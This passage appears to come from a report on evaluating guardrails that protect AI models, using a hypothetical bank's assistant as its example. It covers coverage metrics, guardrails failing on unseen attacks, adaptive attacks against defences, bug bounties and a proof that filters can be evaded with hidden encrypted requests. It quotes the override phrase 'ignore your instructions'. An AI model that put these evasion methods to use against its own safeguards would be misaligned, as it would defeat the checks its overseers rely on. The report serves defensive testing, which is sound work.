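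Robust signals are also scarcer. Every method of scheduling a task in Windows leaves a new task on the system, but no word or phrase appears in every prompt injection. A guardrail that searches for "ignore your instructions" belongs at the bottom of the Center's scale because an attacker can easily change that wording.

The bank has a better chance of catching the attack at the tool call, because a refund it doesn't owe has to go through the refund tool, whatever wording the attacker used. Legitimate refunds go through the tool too, so flagging every call would have low precision. The guardrail needs context, such as whether the bank ever charged the fee. A rule that compares the refund with the customer's account would be robust and fairly precise, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from paraphrasing an internal document for an attacker.

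### How the bank's percentages move

The team has tested at least one implementation of each of the six techniques on its list, so it can report technique coverage of 100%. Its implementation coverage is 40% overall, but varies. The team has tested three of the six ways to misuse the refund tool, but only one of the four ways to send private data out through it.

Suppose that the next ATLAS release adds two techniques that apply to the assistant, and the team lists eight implementations for them.

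| | Techniques tested | Implementations tested |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 6 of 6 (100%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| After the release | 6 of 8 (75%) | 12 of 38 (32%) |
| After testing one implementation of each new technique | 8 of 8 (100%) | 14 of 38 (37%) |

Both figures fall after the release, although the guardrail hasn't changed. The bank has only learned about a gap it already had. A manager who sees a drop from 100% to 75% could easily conclude that something broke. A bank that kept using the old release would go on reporting 100%.

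The last row shows why technique coverage makes a poor target. The team can restore it to 100% with two additions, probably the easiest ones to build. Implementation coverage is harder to restore, but a team can still manipulate it. If the bank removed ten untested implementations from its original list as "unrealistic", its coverage would rise from 40% to 60% without another test. Some removals are justified, so the team should record each one and the reason for it.

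The six techniques are themselves a selection, about 4% of the 140 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS in November 2025. The bank had good reasons to leave most of them out, but "100%" means little to a reader who doesn't know about the omission.

Published averages differ for similar reasons. UltraViolet cites research that puts the average company's coverage at 21% of ATT&CK techniques, while Conifers reports an average of 64% for its own customers. Conifers counted only the techniques relevant to each customer, and the two figures come from different groups of companies. Neither is a sensible benchmark for the bank.

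### What a technique-level map is good for

A coarse map is still useful for deciding what to do next. A grey cell means that no test carries the technique's tag, so if the tags are accurate, the team hasn't tested that technique. A green cell is less informative because it could represent one weak test or a hundred good ones. After the ATLAS release, two grey cells would show the bank's team where to look first.

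The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Defenses in Summary* recommends that defenders start from data on which techniques attackers have actually used, mark on a map the ones they can detect, and decide which gaps to fill first. It then recommends recurring attack tests to provide evidence of whether the detections work.

Maps also help teams find existing work to reuse. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) counts the rules for each technique in four public collections. A team with an empty cell in its own map can see which collections have rules for that technique, though the counts don't measure their quality.

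Even a crude map can show large gaps. Conifers found that its customers had defences for only 63% of the threats their own intelligence had flagged as relevant. A company in that position can start on the missing 37% before deepening its coverage of the other 63%. The bank can make its map more useful by printing a fraction in each cell, such as 4/9 for prompt injection, instead of a colour.

### A statement that the bank can defend

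The bank might be tempted to publish a sentence like this:

> Our AI assistant is protected against 100% of applicable MITRE ATLAS techniques.

The team did test every technique that it considered applicable. But "protected" turns a test into a guarantee, "100%" hides the 18 untested implementations, and "applicable" hides the selection. A reader also can't tell when the bank ran the test. A more careful statement would be longer:

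> Between 21 and 25 September 2026, we ran 300 attacks against the input guardrail of our customer-service assistant, and it stopped all of them. The attacks cover 12 of the 30 implementations we listed for six techniques in the September 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS. We wrote the attacks in advance and tried each one once, in English only, through the chat box and as text in uploaded documents. We did not test attackers who can see the guardrail's scores or who change their attacks in response to refusals. We also did not test scanned images, payment references, forged conversation markers, or instructions spread over several messages. The annex gives the versions of the guardrail and the model, the full list of implementations, and our reasons for leaving out other techniques.

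Each detail limits what a reader can conclude. Naming the ATLAS release fixes the list of techniques, so next year's figure can be compared with this one. The result covers only the channels, language and attacker access that were tested, and not payment references, messages in Bengali or a criminal with a private copy of the guardrail. From the date, readers can work out how many later changes to the assistant, and how many new attacks, the test could not have included.

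The statement gives the count of 300 but does not convert it to a bypass rate. If the bank wants to add a rate, it should include the full range of the upper bound, 1% to 22%.

A short coverage claim in a brochure can still be accurate, for example, "In September 2026, we tested our assistant's input guardrail against 12 known kinds of attack, in English."

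## How guardrails fare on attacks they have not seen

The bank's results cover only known kinds of attack, because its team could list no others. Researchers estimate how a guardrail would do on other kinds by writing new attacks or by testing it on data its developers did not use for training. Guardrails usually do worse on unfamiliar material, but the size of the drop varies widely, and part of the most striking published drop comes from how the study counted.

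### Ten guardrails and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly downloadable guardrail models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and others on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as professional work, such as academic research or a company's security test. Each guardrail classified each prompt once, and its accuracy is the share of prompts it classified correctly.

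Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that benchmark scores may mislead buyers, and that guardrails should be judged mainly on how well they generalise.

Accuracy is a poor way to compare performance on these two sets, though, because they contain very different shares of harmless prompts. The public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. (Young's list of sources contains 100 more harmless prompts than the stated total allows, but the other tables fit these numbers.) A guardrail that never blocked anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, an apparent drop of 31 points even though it detected nothing in either.

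Young also reports how each guardrail did on all 935 harmful prompts together, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of them, or about 767. It classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly, and at most 10 of those 49 were harmless. It therefore caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new attacks, and the rest of the 767 were public ones. The same calculation for six of the guardrails gives:

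| Guardrail | Reported accuracy, public prompts | Reported accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
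| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

After the correction, Qwen3Guard's drop is still more than 50 points, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop disappears. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about one harmful prompt in five in both sets, and its public score looked better only because it rarely blocks harmless prompts. So Young's claim that all the models did substantially worse on new attacks isn't true for detecting harmful prompts.

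The table also shows why a small gap is a bad reason to choose a guardrail. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has the smallest gap, but the larger Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught nearly as many of the new attacks and far more of the old ones. It also classified 88% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 66% for the smaller model. The smaller model may not have been working properly, since in 11.1% of its responses it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Young also reports that it allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts, which fits its detection rate of 50% only if more than a third of the harmful prompts produced no readable verdict.

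### What the drop might mean

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on the public prompts or very similar ones, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this. Such training, called contamination, inflates a guardrail's test score. Most of the public attacks are role-play and similar jailbreaks, while many of the new ones are polite questions from a supposed researcher or consultant. Even a guardrail that was never trained on the public prompts could catch fewer of the polite questions. To isolate the effect of contamination, researchers would have to test the guardrail on new role-play jailbreaks written in the old style.

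Some of the new prompts may not be harmful by the guardrails' standards. Young's examples include a customer who asks for a late refund because her grandmother has died, and someone who asks which household chemicals people should never mix. The bank would want the first request to reach its assistant, and the answer to the second is ordinary safety advice. Yet the error figures imply that Young expected guardrails to block borderline questions like the one about chemicals. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but Alibaba's developers might not have agreed with them.

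Young points out that the new set is also small and came from a single study whose author had ideas about which attacks would work. Chance could move Qwen3Guard's result by about eight points either way, which is far too little to explain the drop, but the choice of prompts could matter more.

The template, meaning the instructions wrapped around each prompt, is a less likely explanation for the drop, at least for Qwen3Guard. Young tried seven templates on five of the guardrails. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, so a poor template can greatly lower a score. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, or about 14 prompts. Even if all 14 were among the new prompts, that would account for only ten points of the drop. Young did not repeat this check for LlamaGuard-3-8B or Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, so their low scores may partly reflect the template.

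The results should still concern anyone who chose Qwen3Guard for its benchmark score. It caught nine-tenths of the public attacks but missed about two-thirds of a plausible set of new prompts. The study can't show how much of that gap is due to memorisation, a harder kind of attack, or disagreement about what counts as harmful.

### Holding out whole datasets

Researchers who train their own classifiers can rule out contamination from their own training data because they know what went into it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. His classifiers use the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes a prompt, rather than the text itself.

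Fomin first tested the guardrails in the usual way, by mixing all the datasets, training on four-fifths of the prompts and testing on the rest. With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the AUROC was 0.996. He then left out one dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the one left out, and the AUROC fell to 0.912. With three other language models, it fell by between 8 and 16.5 points.

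For each of six datasets, Fomin compares a classifier's accuracy with and without other prompts from that dataset in its training data. The two columns use different samples of prompts, so small differences between them mean little.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, with harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
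| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, with harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, with harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Instruction overrides, with harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The drops are probably partly because a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. A classifier that learns to treat anything formatted like an Enron email as harmless will be right about those emails in the datasets, but it will miss an attack inside an email. Fomin trained another classifier to guess which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. However, deleting the 14 most obvious shortcuts barely changed the AUROC, so he doesn't claim that they cause the gap. None of seven standard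 remedies closed the gap.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several detectors on 694 prompts from three public datasets, then tested them on three other collections that they had not used in any training decision. They removed overlapping prompts and fixed each detector's threshold before the final test. RoBERTa, a small language model trained as a classifier, had an AUROC of 0.982 on new prompts from the training datasets. On an outside collection of harmful requests and everyday instructions, its AUROC fell to 0.868, and its detection rate at a 5% false positive rate fell from 96% to 58%.

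But one of their detectors, which only counts words and word pairs, did better on unfamiliar data. Its AUROC rose from 0.896 on the familiar datasets to 0.923 on a collection of injections mixed with harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. Those injections probably repeat certain phrases, which would make them easy to detect even though the collection was new to the detector. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) also found that a simple word-count classifier could compete with larger guardrails when the test prompts came from the same datasets as its training prompts.

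These studies support Young's main point that a high score on familiar data is weak evidence about unfamiliar data, but the size of the loss varies. Fomin found drops in accuracy of 1 to 25 points, much smaller than Qwen3Guard's, possibly because public datasets resemble one another more than they resemble Young's professional-sounding requests. Fomin also warns that his method understates the problem when the datasets' attacks were collected in the same way.

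The same guardrail can catch most of the attacks in one unseen dataset and miss most of those in another. When Fomin left InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions planted in tool results, out of the training data, the classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in it, while the one based on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. But the Llama-based classifier caught only 42.8% of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, though it caught 90.8% of AdvBench, a similar set.

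### One detector in three studies

Testers can easily misread a low score on new data, as a detector from the company ProtectAI shows. According to *GuardNet* (2026), the detector's second version had a perfect F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, on a benchmark that overlapped with public data. It scored zero on 200 unseen prompts from JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* presents this as evidence of memorisation.

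A simpler explanation for the zero on JailbreakBench is that ProtectAI trained the detector to find prompt injections, and JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are mostly plain requests for harmful content, with no injection in them. When Fomin tested the same detector on other plain harmful requests, it flagged none of those either, but it did flag 73.6% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a password. Memorisation may still have contributed to the perfect score, but the zero isn't evidence of that.

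The detector's scope can't fully explain its failures, because Fomin found that it caught only 8% of indirect injections. Akinrele and Gowda also tested it, as part of the LLM Guard toolkit. It performed about as well as their best detectors on a standard injection benchmark, so a bank that tested it only there would have missed how poorly it did on the collection with suspicious-looking harmless prompts, where it caught 0.3% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%.

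### Why a pass does not carry over

Contamination is likely because the field draws on so few sources. AdvBench, for example, appears in Fomin's datasets and in Akinrele and Gowda's training data. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) examines a detector whose reference data also includes AdvBench. Guardrail developers who collect jailbreaks from the internet will probably find the same prompts that testing tools store. If the bank buys such a guardrail and tests it with one of those tools, some of the test prompts may also be in the guardrail's training data. The bank usually can't check, because few vendors publish every prompt they trained on.

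A team can also fit its guardrail to the test without training on it. Suppose the bank compares ten settings, each of which really lets through 5% of attacks, on the same kind of 100-attack test. If the results are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one setting lets through two attacks or fewer. The bank would choose that one and report a bypass rate of 2% or less, though the setting is no better than the other nine. Repeatedly fixing the guardrail against the same attacks has a similar effect.

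Changing a guardrail to score better on a test can make it worse at detecting attacks the test leaves out. Tehabsim and colleagues studied detectors that compare each prompt with stored examples of attacks and harmless messages. When they changed the examples to catch more of one family of jailbreaks, the detectors sometimes caught fewer jailbreaks from other families.

False alarms can also rise on unfamiliar input, and ordinary customers' messages can be as unfamiliar to a guardrail as new attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of a tidy collection of harmless instructions, then applied them to messages from real chatbot users. One detector wrongly flagged 12% to 27% of these messages, depending on the language model it monitored.

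A tester who works from a catalogue is limited to attacks that someone has found and reported, but an attacker can pick whichever attack the guardrail handles worst. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) shows what this does to an average. Its developers tested it on three kinds of attack that were absent from its training data. At its normal threshold it caught all 60 prompts with meaningless characters added, all 100 encoded prompts, and none of the 60 that split a harmful request into parts. That is 73% overall, but an attacker who uses only the last kind will always get through. (A much lower threshold caught all three kinds, though probably with more false alarms.)

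*Reflex-Guard* succeeded on encoded prompts because it decodes them before classifying them. Without that step, it caught only 7% of them. Although the attack was new to the classifier, the people who built the guardrail had anticipated it. They could hardly have prepared in the same way for an encoding they had never thought of.

### A theorem about filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no fast filter can stop every harmful prompt, including those nobody has thought of, for every possible model. The main theorem assumes that the filter does much less computation than the model it protects, which is usually true because companies want guardrails to be cheap. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but that others can solve only by doing a long series of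 calculations in order, so adding more computers doesn't help.

Their puzzle uses repeated squaring. The creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and asks for

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

which means squaring *r* a total of *t* times and keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. Take *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. A solver squares ten times and arrives at 16. The creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and has a shortcut. The exponent 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is simply 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large *t*, the creator still needs only a moment, but the solver needs as long as the creator chooses.

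The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking message. A language model writes by choosing randomly among likely words, and the attacker replaces the random numbers behind those choices with the hidden data. Because the hidden data look random too, the message reads like any other. The model that receives it recovers the hidden data from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell the message from a harmless one.

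The theorem shows only that such a model exists. Someone has to build the model to look for hidden puzzles, which a dishonest customer can't do to the bank's assistant. The result gives no bypass rate for any real guardrail, and doesn't show that an ordinary attacker can always find a way past one. Ball and colleagues also prove versions for stronger filters, but in those the model shares a secret with the attacker or has its own key. The theorems matter more to a bank that doesn't trust its model's supplier.

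Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters. They again use a specially built model, with a definition of harm designed to fit it. They note that output filters are easy to build when the harm is easy to recognise, such as a refund that doesn't match any fee the bank charged.

Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived but still conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. They point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum that cost more than $60 million. Their argument is a good reason to distrust any vendor who promises that a filter will stop all harmful prompts whatever model it protects, but it is little help in judging whether a particular filter is worth having.

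The idea behind the proof also applies to ordinary attacks. A guardrail is vulnerable whenever the model can interpret something that the guardrail can't, such as an encoded message or a less common language. Developers can close these gaps after finding them, which they can't do with a time-lock puzzle.

### The case for testing known attacks

Catalogue tests are still useful because many attackers copy published attacks, which takes less effort than inventing new ones. Akinrele and Gowda cite a 2025 analysis by Pathade of more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts, in which many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. This suggests that successful attacks share patterns that a guardrail can learn. But they also cite WildTeaming, a 2024 project that found thousands of new groups of jailbreak tactics in real conversations with chatbots, so it isn't safe to assume that every attacker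 copies.

Known attacks can also keep working for years. Young's public set includes jailbreaks shared online in 2022 and 2023. Two years or more after their publication, the guardrails still wrongly allowed such jailbreaks in 46% of verdicts overall. A bank that skipped known attacks to concentrate on new ones could miss weaknesses that anyone could exploit with a jailbreak found through an online search.

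The bank can also learn more from a guardrail's failure on a known attack than from a pass. If the guardrail lets through an attack that works against the assistant, the bank has a problem, whether or not the attack was in the guardrail's training data. Contamination can only make a guardrail look better than it is, so one that does badly on public attacks may do even worse on new ones. In Young's test, LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the public attacks. In Fomin's results, Llama Guard caught 29% of jailbreaks but 97% of plain harmful requests. A buyer who needs protection from jailbreaks could rule it out on published attacks alone.

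Some guardrails also work against some new attacks, as Fomin's results for SafeGuard and InjecAgent show. But the bank can't tell whether its own guardrail is one of them from a pass on public attacks.

### Keeping a private held-out set

To find out how its guardrail handles unseen attacks, the bank needs a private held-out set of attacks that the guardrail's developers can't have trained on and that its own engineers haven't used for tuning. Another public dataset won't do, because the bank doesn't know what data the vendor used.

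People who don't work on the guardrail should write the set, and there should be several of them, so that it doesn't reflect one person's idea of a clever attack. Part of it should consist of new wordings of the 12 implementations that the bank has already tested. The rest should use implementations that the bank has not tested, such as forged conversation markers and payment references, along with some that the writers think of themselves. Keeping the parts separate avoids the problem in Young's study, where the new prompts differed in both age and kind. If the guardrail stops nearly all of the original 300 attacks, the two parts help explain what it has learned:

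| New wordings of tested implementations | Untested implementations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly stopped | Mostly stopped | The guardrail recognises more than the attacks it was tuned on |
| Mostly stopped | Often missed | It recognises the 12 mechanisms but not others |
| Often missed | Often missed | It has learned the wording of the original attacks |

The test set also needs legitimate messages, preferably real ones with customers' details removed. The bank should report detection and false positives separately, so that a change in the mix of attacks and legitimate messages isn't mistaken for a change in the guardrail. The attacks and the legitimate messages should be similar in length and format. If every attack arrives in a PDF and every legitimate message in the chat box, a guardrail could score well just by blocking PDFs. As a check, the team can train a simple word-count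 classifier on half the set and test it on the other half. If the classifier does nearly as well as the guardrail, the set is probably too easy.

Before using the set, the team should search for near-copies of prompts in the original 300 and in well-known public collections, and replace any it finds. Akinrele and Gowda first put all their prompts into a standard form so that extra spaces or unusual characters couldn't hide a duplicate. The team should then freeze the guardrail's version and threshold, write down what result would be good enough, and run the test.

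The set is hard to keep private afterwards. If the guardrail or the model runs on a vendor's servers, each test sends the attacks to the vendor, which might keep them and train on them. The bank can forbid this in the contract or run the test on a copy it hosts itself. It should also keep the attacks out of shared code repositories and the tools its engineers use every day.

The engineers should receive only the totals at first. Once they have read a missed attack and changed the guardrail to stop it, that attack belongs with the original 300, and someone has to write a replacement. An engineer who sees only totals can still tune the guardrail to the held-out set by trying ten settings and keeping the one with the best score. The bank should therefore save the held-out set for major decisions, such as whether to buy a guardrail or release a new version, and use the original 300 for everyday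 work.

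## Testing with attackers who adapt

Even a carefully kept held-out test set is fixed, whereas a real attacker who sees a refusal tries something else. An adaptive attacker is a person or program that changes the attack in response to the guardrail's behaviour.

A fixed set of attacks estimates what share of a certain kind of attack gets through. In an adaptive test, the attacker looks for the guardrail's weakest point, and the test measures how much work it takes to find. Suppose two guardrails each stop 297 of the same 300 attacks. The first guardrail's three misses are flukes that it would block after almost any change in wording. The second's three misses all use the same trick, which works for any refund once someone notices it. Both guardrails have a bypass rate of 1%, but an attacker who experiments for an afternoon would probably get past only the second.

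The bank still needs its fixed set of 300 attacks so it can run them before and after an update and compare the results. Adaptive tests are harder to compare because the results depend on who attacked and for how long. The same testers will also be faster next time because they remember what worked.

### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers learned this lesson with programs that recognise images. An attacker can make such a program mistake a cat for a lorry by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Many researchers proposed defences, tested them against existing attacks and reported good results. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) then adapted the attacks to particular defences and broke some that had passed their developers' own tests. In the closest parallel to guardrails, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten methods for detecting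 altered images.

Carlini and Tramèr have since helped to repeat the exercise with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has forgotten the lesson. Developers of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections mostly test them on published prompts, or with general-purpose attack programs that use little computing power.

### Twelve defences

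Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, while Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model to resist attacks. The other six are guardrails. ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor classify text. Data Sentinel and MELON look for injections with a check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know.

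The study used four kinds of attacker, all of which propose an attack, score the result, keep the most promising attempts and revise them:

- A gradient-based program uses the model's internal calculations to choose its changes.
- A reinforcement-learning program trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress.
- A search program has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
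- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence only with the attackers they expected to work against it. For most of the injection defences they used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks and reads text that an attacker has planted. They selected 80 scenarios and left out the benchmark's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack template with the search program for two of the four models they tested.

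| Guardrail | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Legitimate tasks that Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

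The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a guardrail, so the zeros in that column are not evidence that the guardrails stopped it. PIGuard resisted the search program best, but Gemini completed only about half as many legitimate tasks with PIGuard as without it. Prompt Guard barely interfered with either legitimate tasks or attacks.

Results for the other defences were similar. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search program reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning program succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. For the prompt-based defences, the contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks is weaker than it looks in the paper. Nasr and colleagues say that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but that figure comes from Spotlighting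 combined with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. With Gemini, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting, so even a fixed test would have exposed the weakness.

The study tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be for a typical criminal. The attackers had ample computing power, and their search program saw each detector's score and verdict, neither of which the bank's dishonest customer would see. But when the search program succeeded against Gemini behind one of the four text classifiers, it typically needed only 21 to 46 queries. The study also left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would have failed by design in most of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues note that those defences suit only a limited range of tasks.

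### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues compared the search program with the people in the competition on 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, since up to 500 of them tried each scenario and the program had one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

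Human attacks often had a low average success rate. With Prompt Guard in front of GPT-5 Mini, about 1% of submissions worked. That average includes beginners and people who kept resubmitting failed attacks, so it is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker could do. It can also make a guardrail look harmful. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard and 23.8% with it. Prompt Guard probably didn't cause the increase, since different people may have attempted the two versions or put in different amounts of effort.

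### Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence that a guardrail can withstand skilled attackers comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained input and output guardrails on them. The forbidden content concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

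They ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. The top reward of $15,000 was for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

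However, that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary users' traffic, which would make it useless as a product. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computing required, but Sharma and colleagues tested it only with automated attacks. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 4.4% of those attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without the guardrails.

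Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration system for a week in February 2025. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By then, 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours on it. They had an advantage over real attackers, because an automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic made no repairs during the week.

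In the earlier bounty, a software error also produced an apparent universal jailbreak by continuing to show participants text for a short while after the output guardrail had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifiers. The bank should count such a failure in its own test, because its customers use the whole system, including any software errors.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the original design with three successors. (This Cunningham works at Anthropic, not MITRE.) The paper counts an attack as high-risk if it gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in half the detail an unguarded model gives.

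| System | Attack queries | High-risk attacks found | Refusals in live traffic | Computing cost, relative to the original design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
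| Final system, which first checks the model's internal calculations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions.

The new design uses far less computing power, but its gain in robustness is less certain. At the original design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The final system's rate can't be distinguished from that of the system before it. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. Cunningham and colleagues compare their false-positive rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the original design refused only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of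 that fall.

Bounty participants can also miss flaws that other testers find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

These results seem to conflict with those of Nasr and colleagues because the two groups defined success differently. Nasr and colleagues counted any scenario in which the attacker achieved the goal, while Anthropic looked for one strategy that worked on a whole list of questions. All 339 participants in Anthropic's public demonstration got past the first question, so by the looser standard the system failed against every one of them. Anthropic's standard makes sense for weapons, where an amateur would need many correct answers in a row, but the looser standard suits the bank, where a single forbidden refund is a loss.

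Anthropic's classifiers also have an easier task because they screen for content that is objectionable in itself, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. An injected request for a refund is not objectionable in itself, so the bank's problem is closer to the one that Nasr and colleagues studied.

### How long a bypass takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly attacks new models and records how long the attacks take its experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports an increase from minutes to several hours. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

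The most recent figure, from May 2026, is the roughly six hours AISI's team took to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The 40-fold figure applies only to certain kinds of malicious request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team says that developers have concentrated on a subset of misuse, and that bypasses for other requests take his team about ten minutes. He also reports a range of about 30 minutes to five hours between providers. Refund fraud is unlikely to be among the subjects that developers defend most heavily, so the bank shouldn't assume that an attacker would need six hours.

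Public competitions collect far more attempts than a small team can make. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that more than 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts against 22 anonymised models succeeded, or about 3%. Every model failed at least some of the time. The figures probably come from the public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

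A competition's results are harder to compare if contestants know which model they are attacking, because they may all pick the one with the weakest reputation. The organisers of a later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), gave 13 models a different set of false names for each contestant. Each contestant saw the models listed alphabetically by false name, with the first selected by default, so the default model was effectively random.

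### Running an adaptive test

The bank's team should write down the terms of the test before anyone starts. Otherwise, the team could stop early after a good result or keep going until it gets one. A modest plan might look like this:

| Item | The bank's choice |
|---|---|
| Access | Three testers use only the chat box and uploads. Three also have a copy of the guardrail that shows its scores. All six get a description of the defences |
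| Goals | Ten, such as a refund that the bank doesn't owe or another customer's balance |
| Human budget | 20 hours per tester |
| Automated budget | Five separate runs per goal, with up to 800 queries in each |
| Success | A forbidden entry in the dummy ledger, or a leak that a person has confirmed |
| Stopping rule | Testers use their full 20 hours, even after a success. A run ends when it achieves its goal or uses up its queries |

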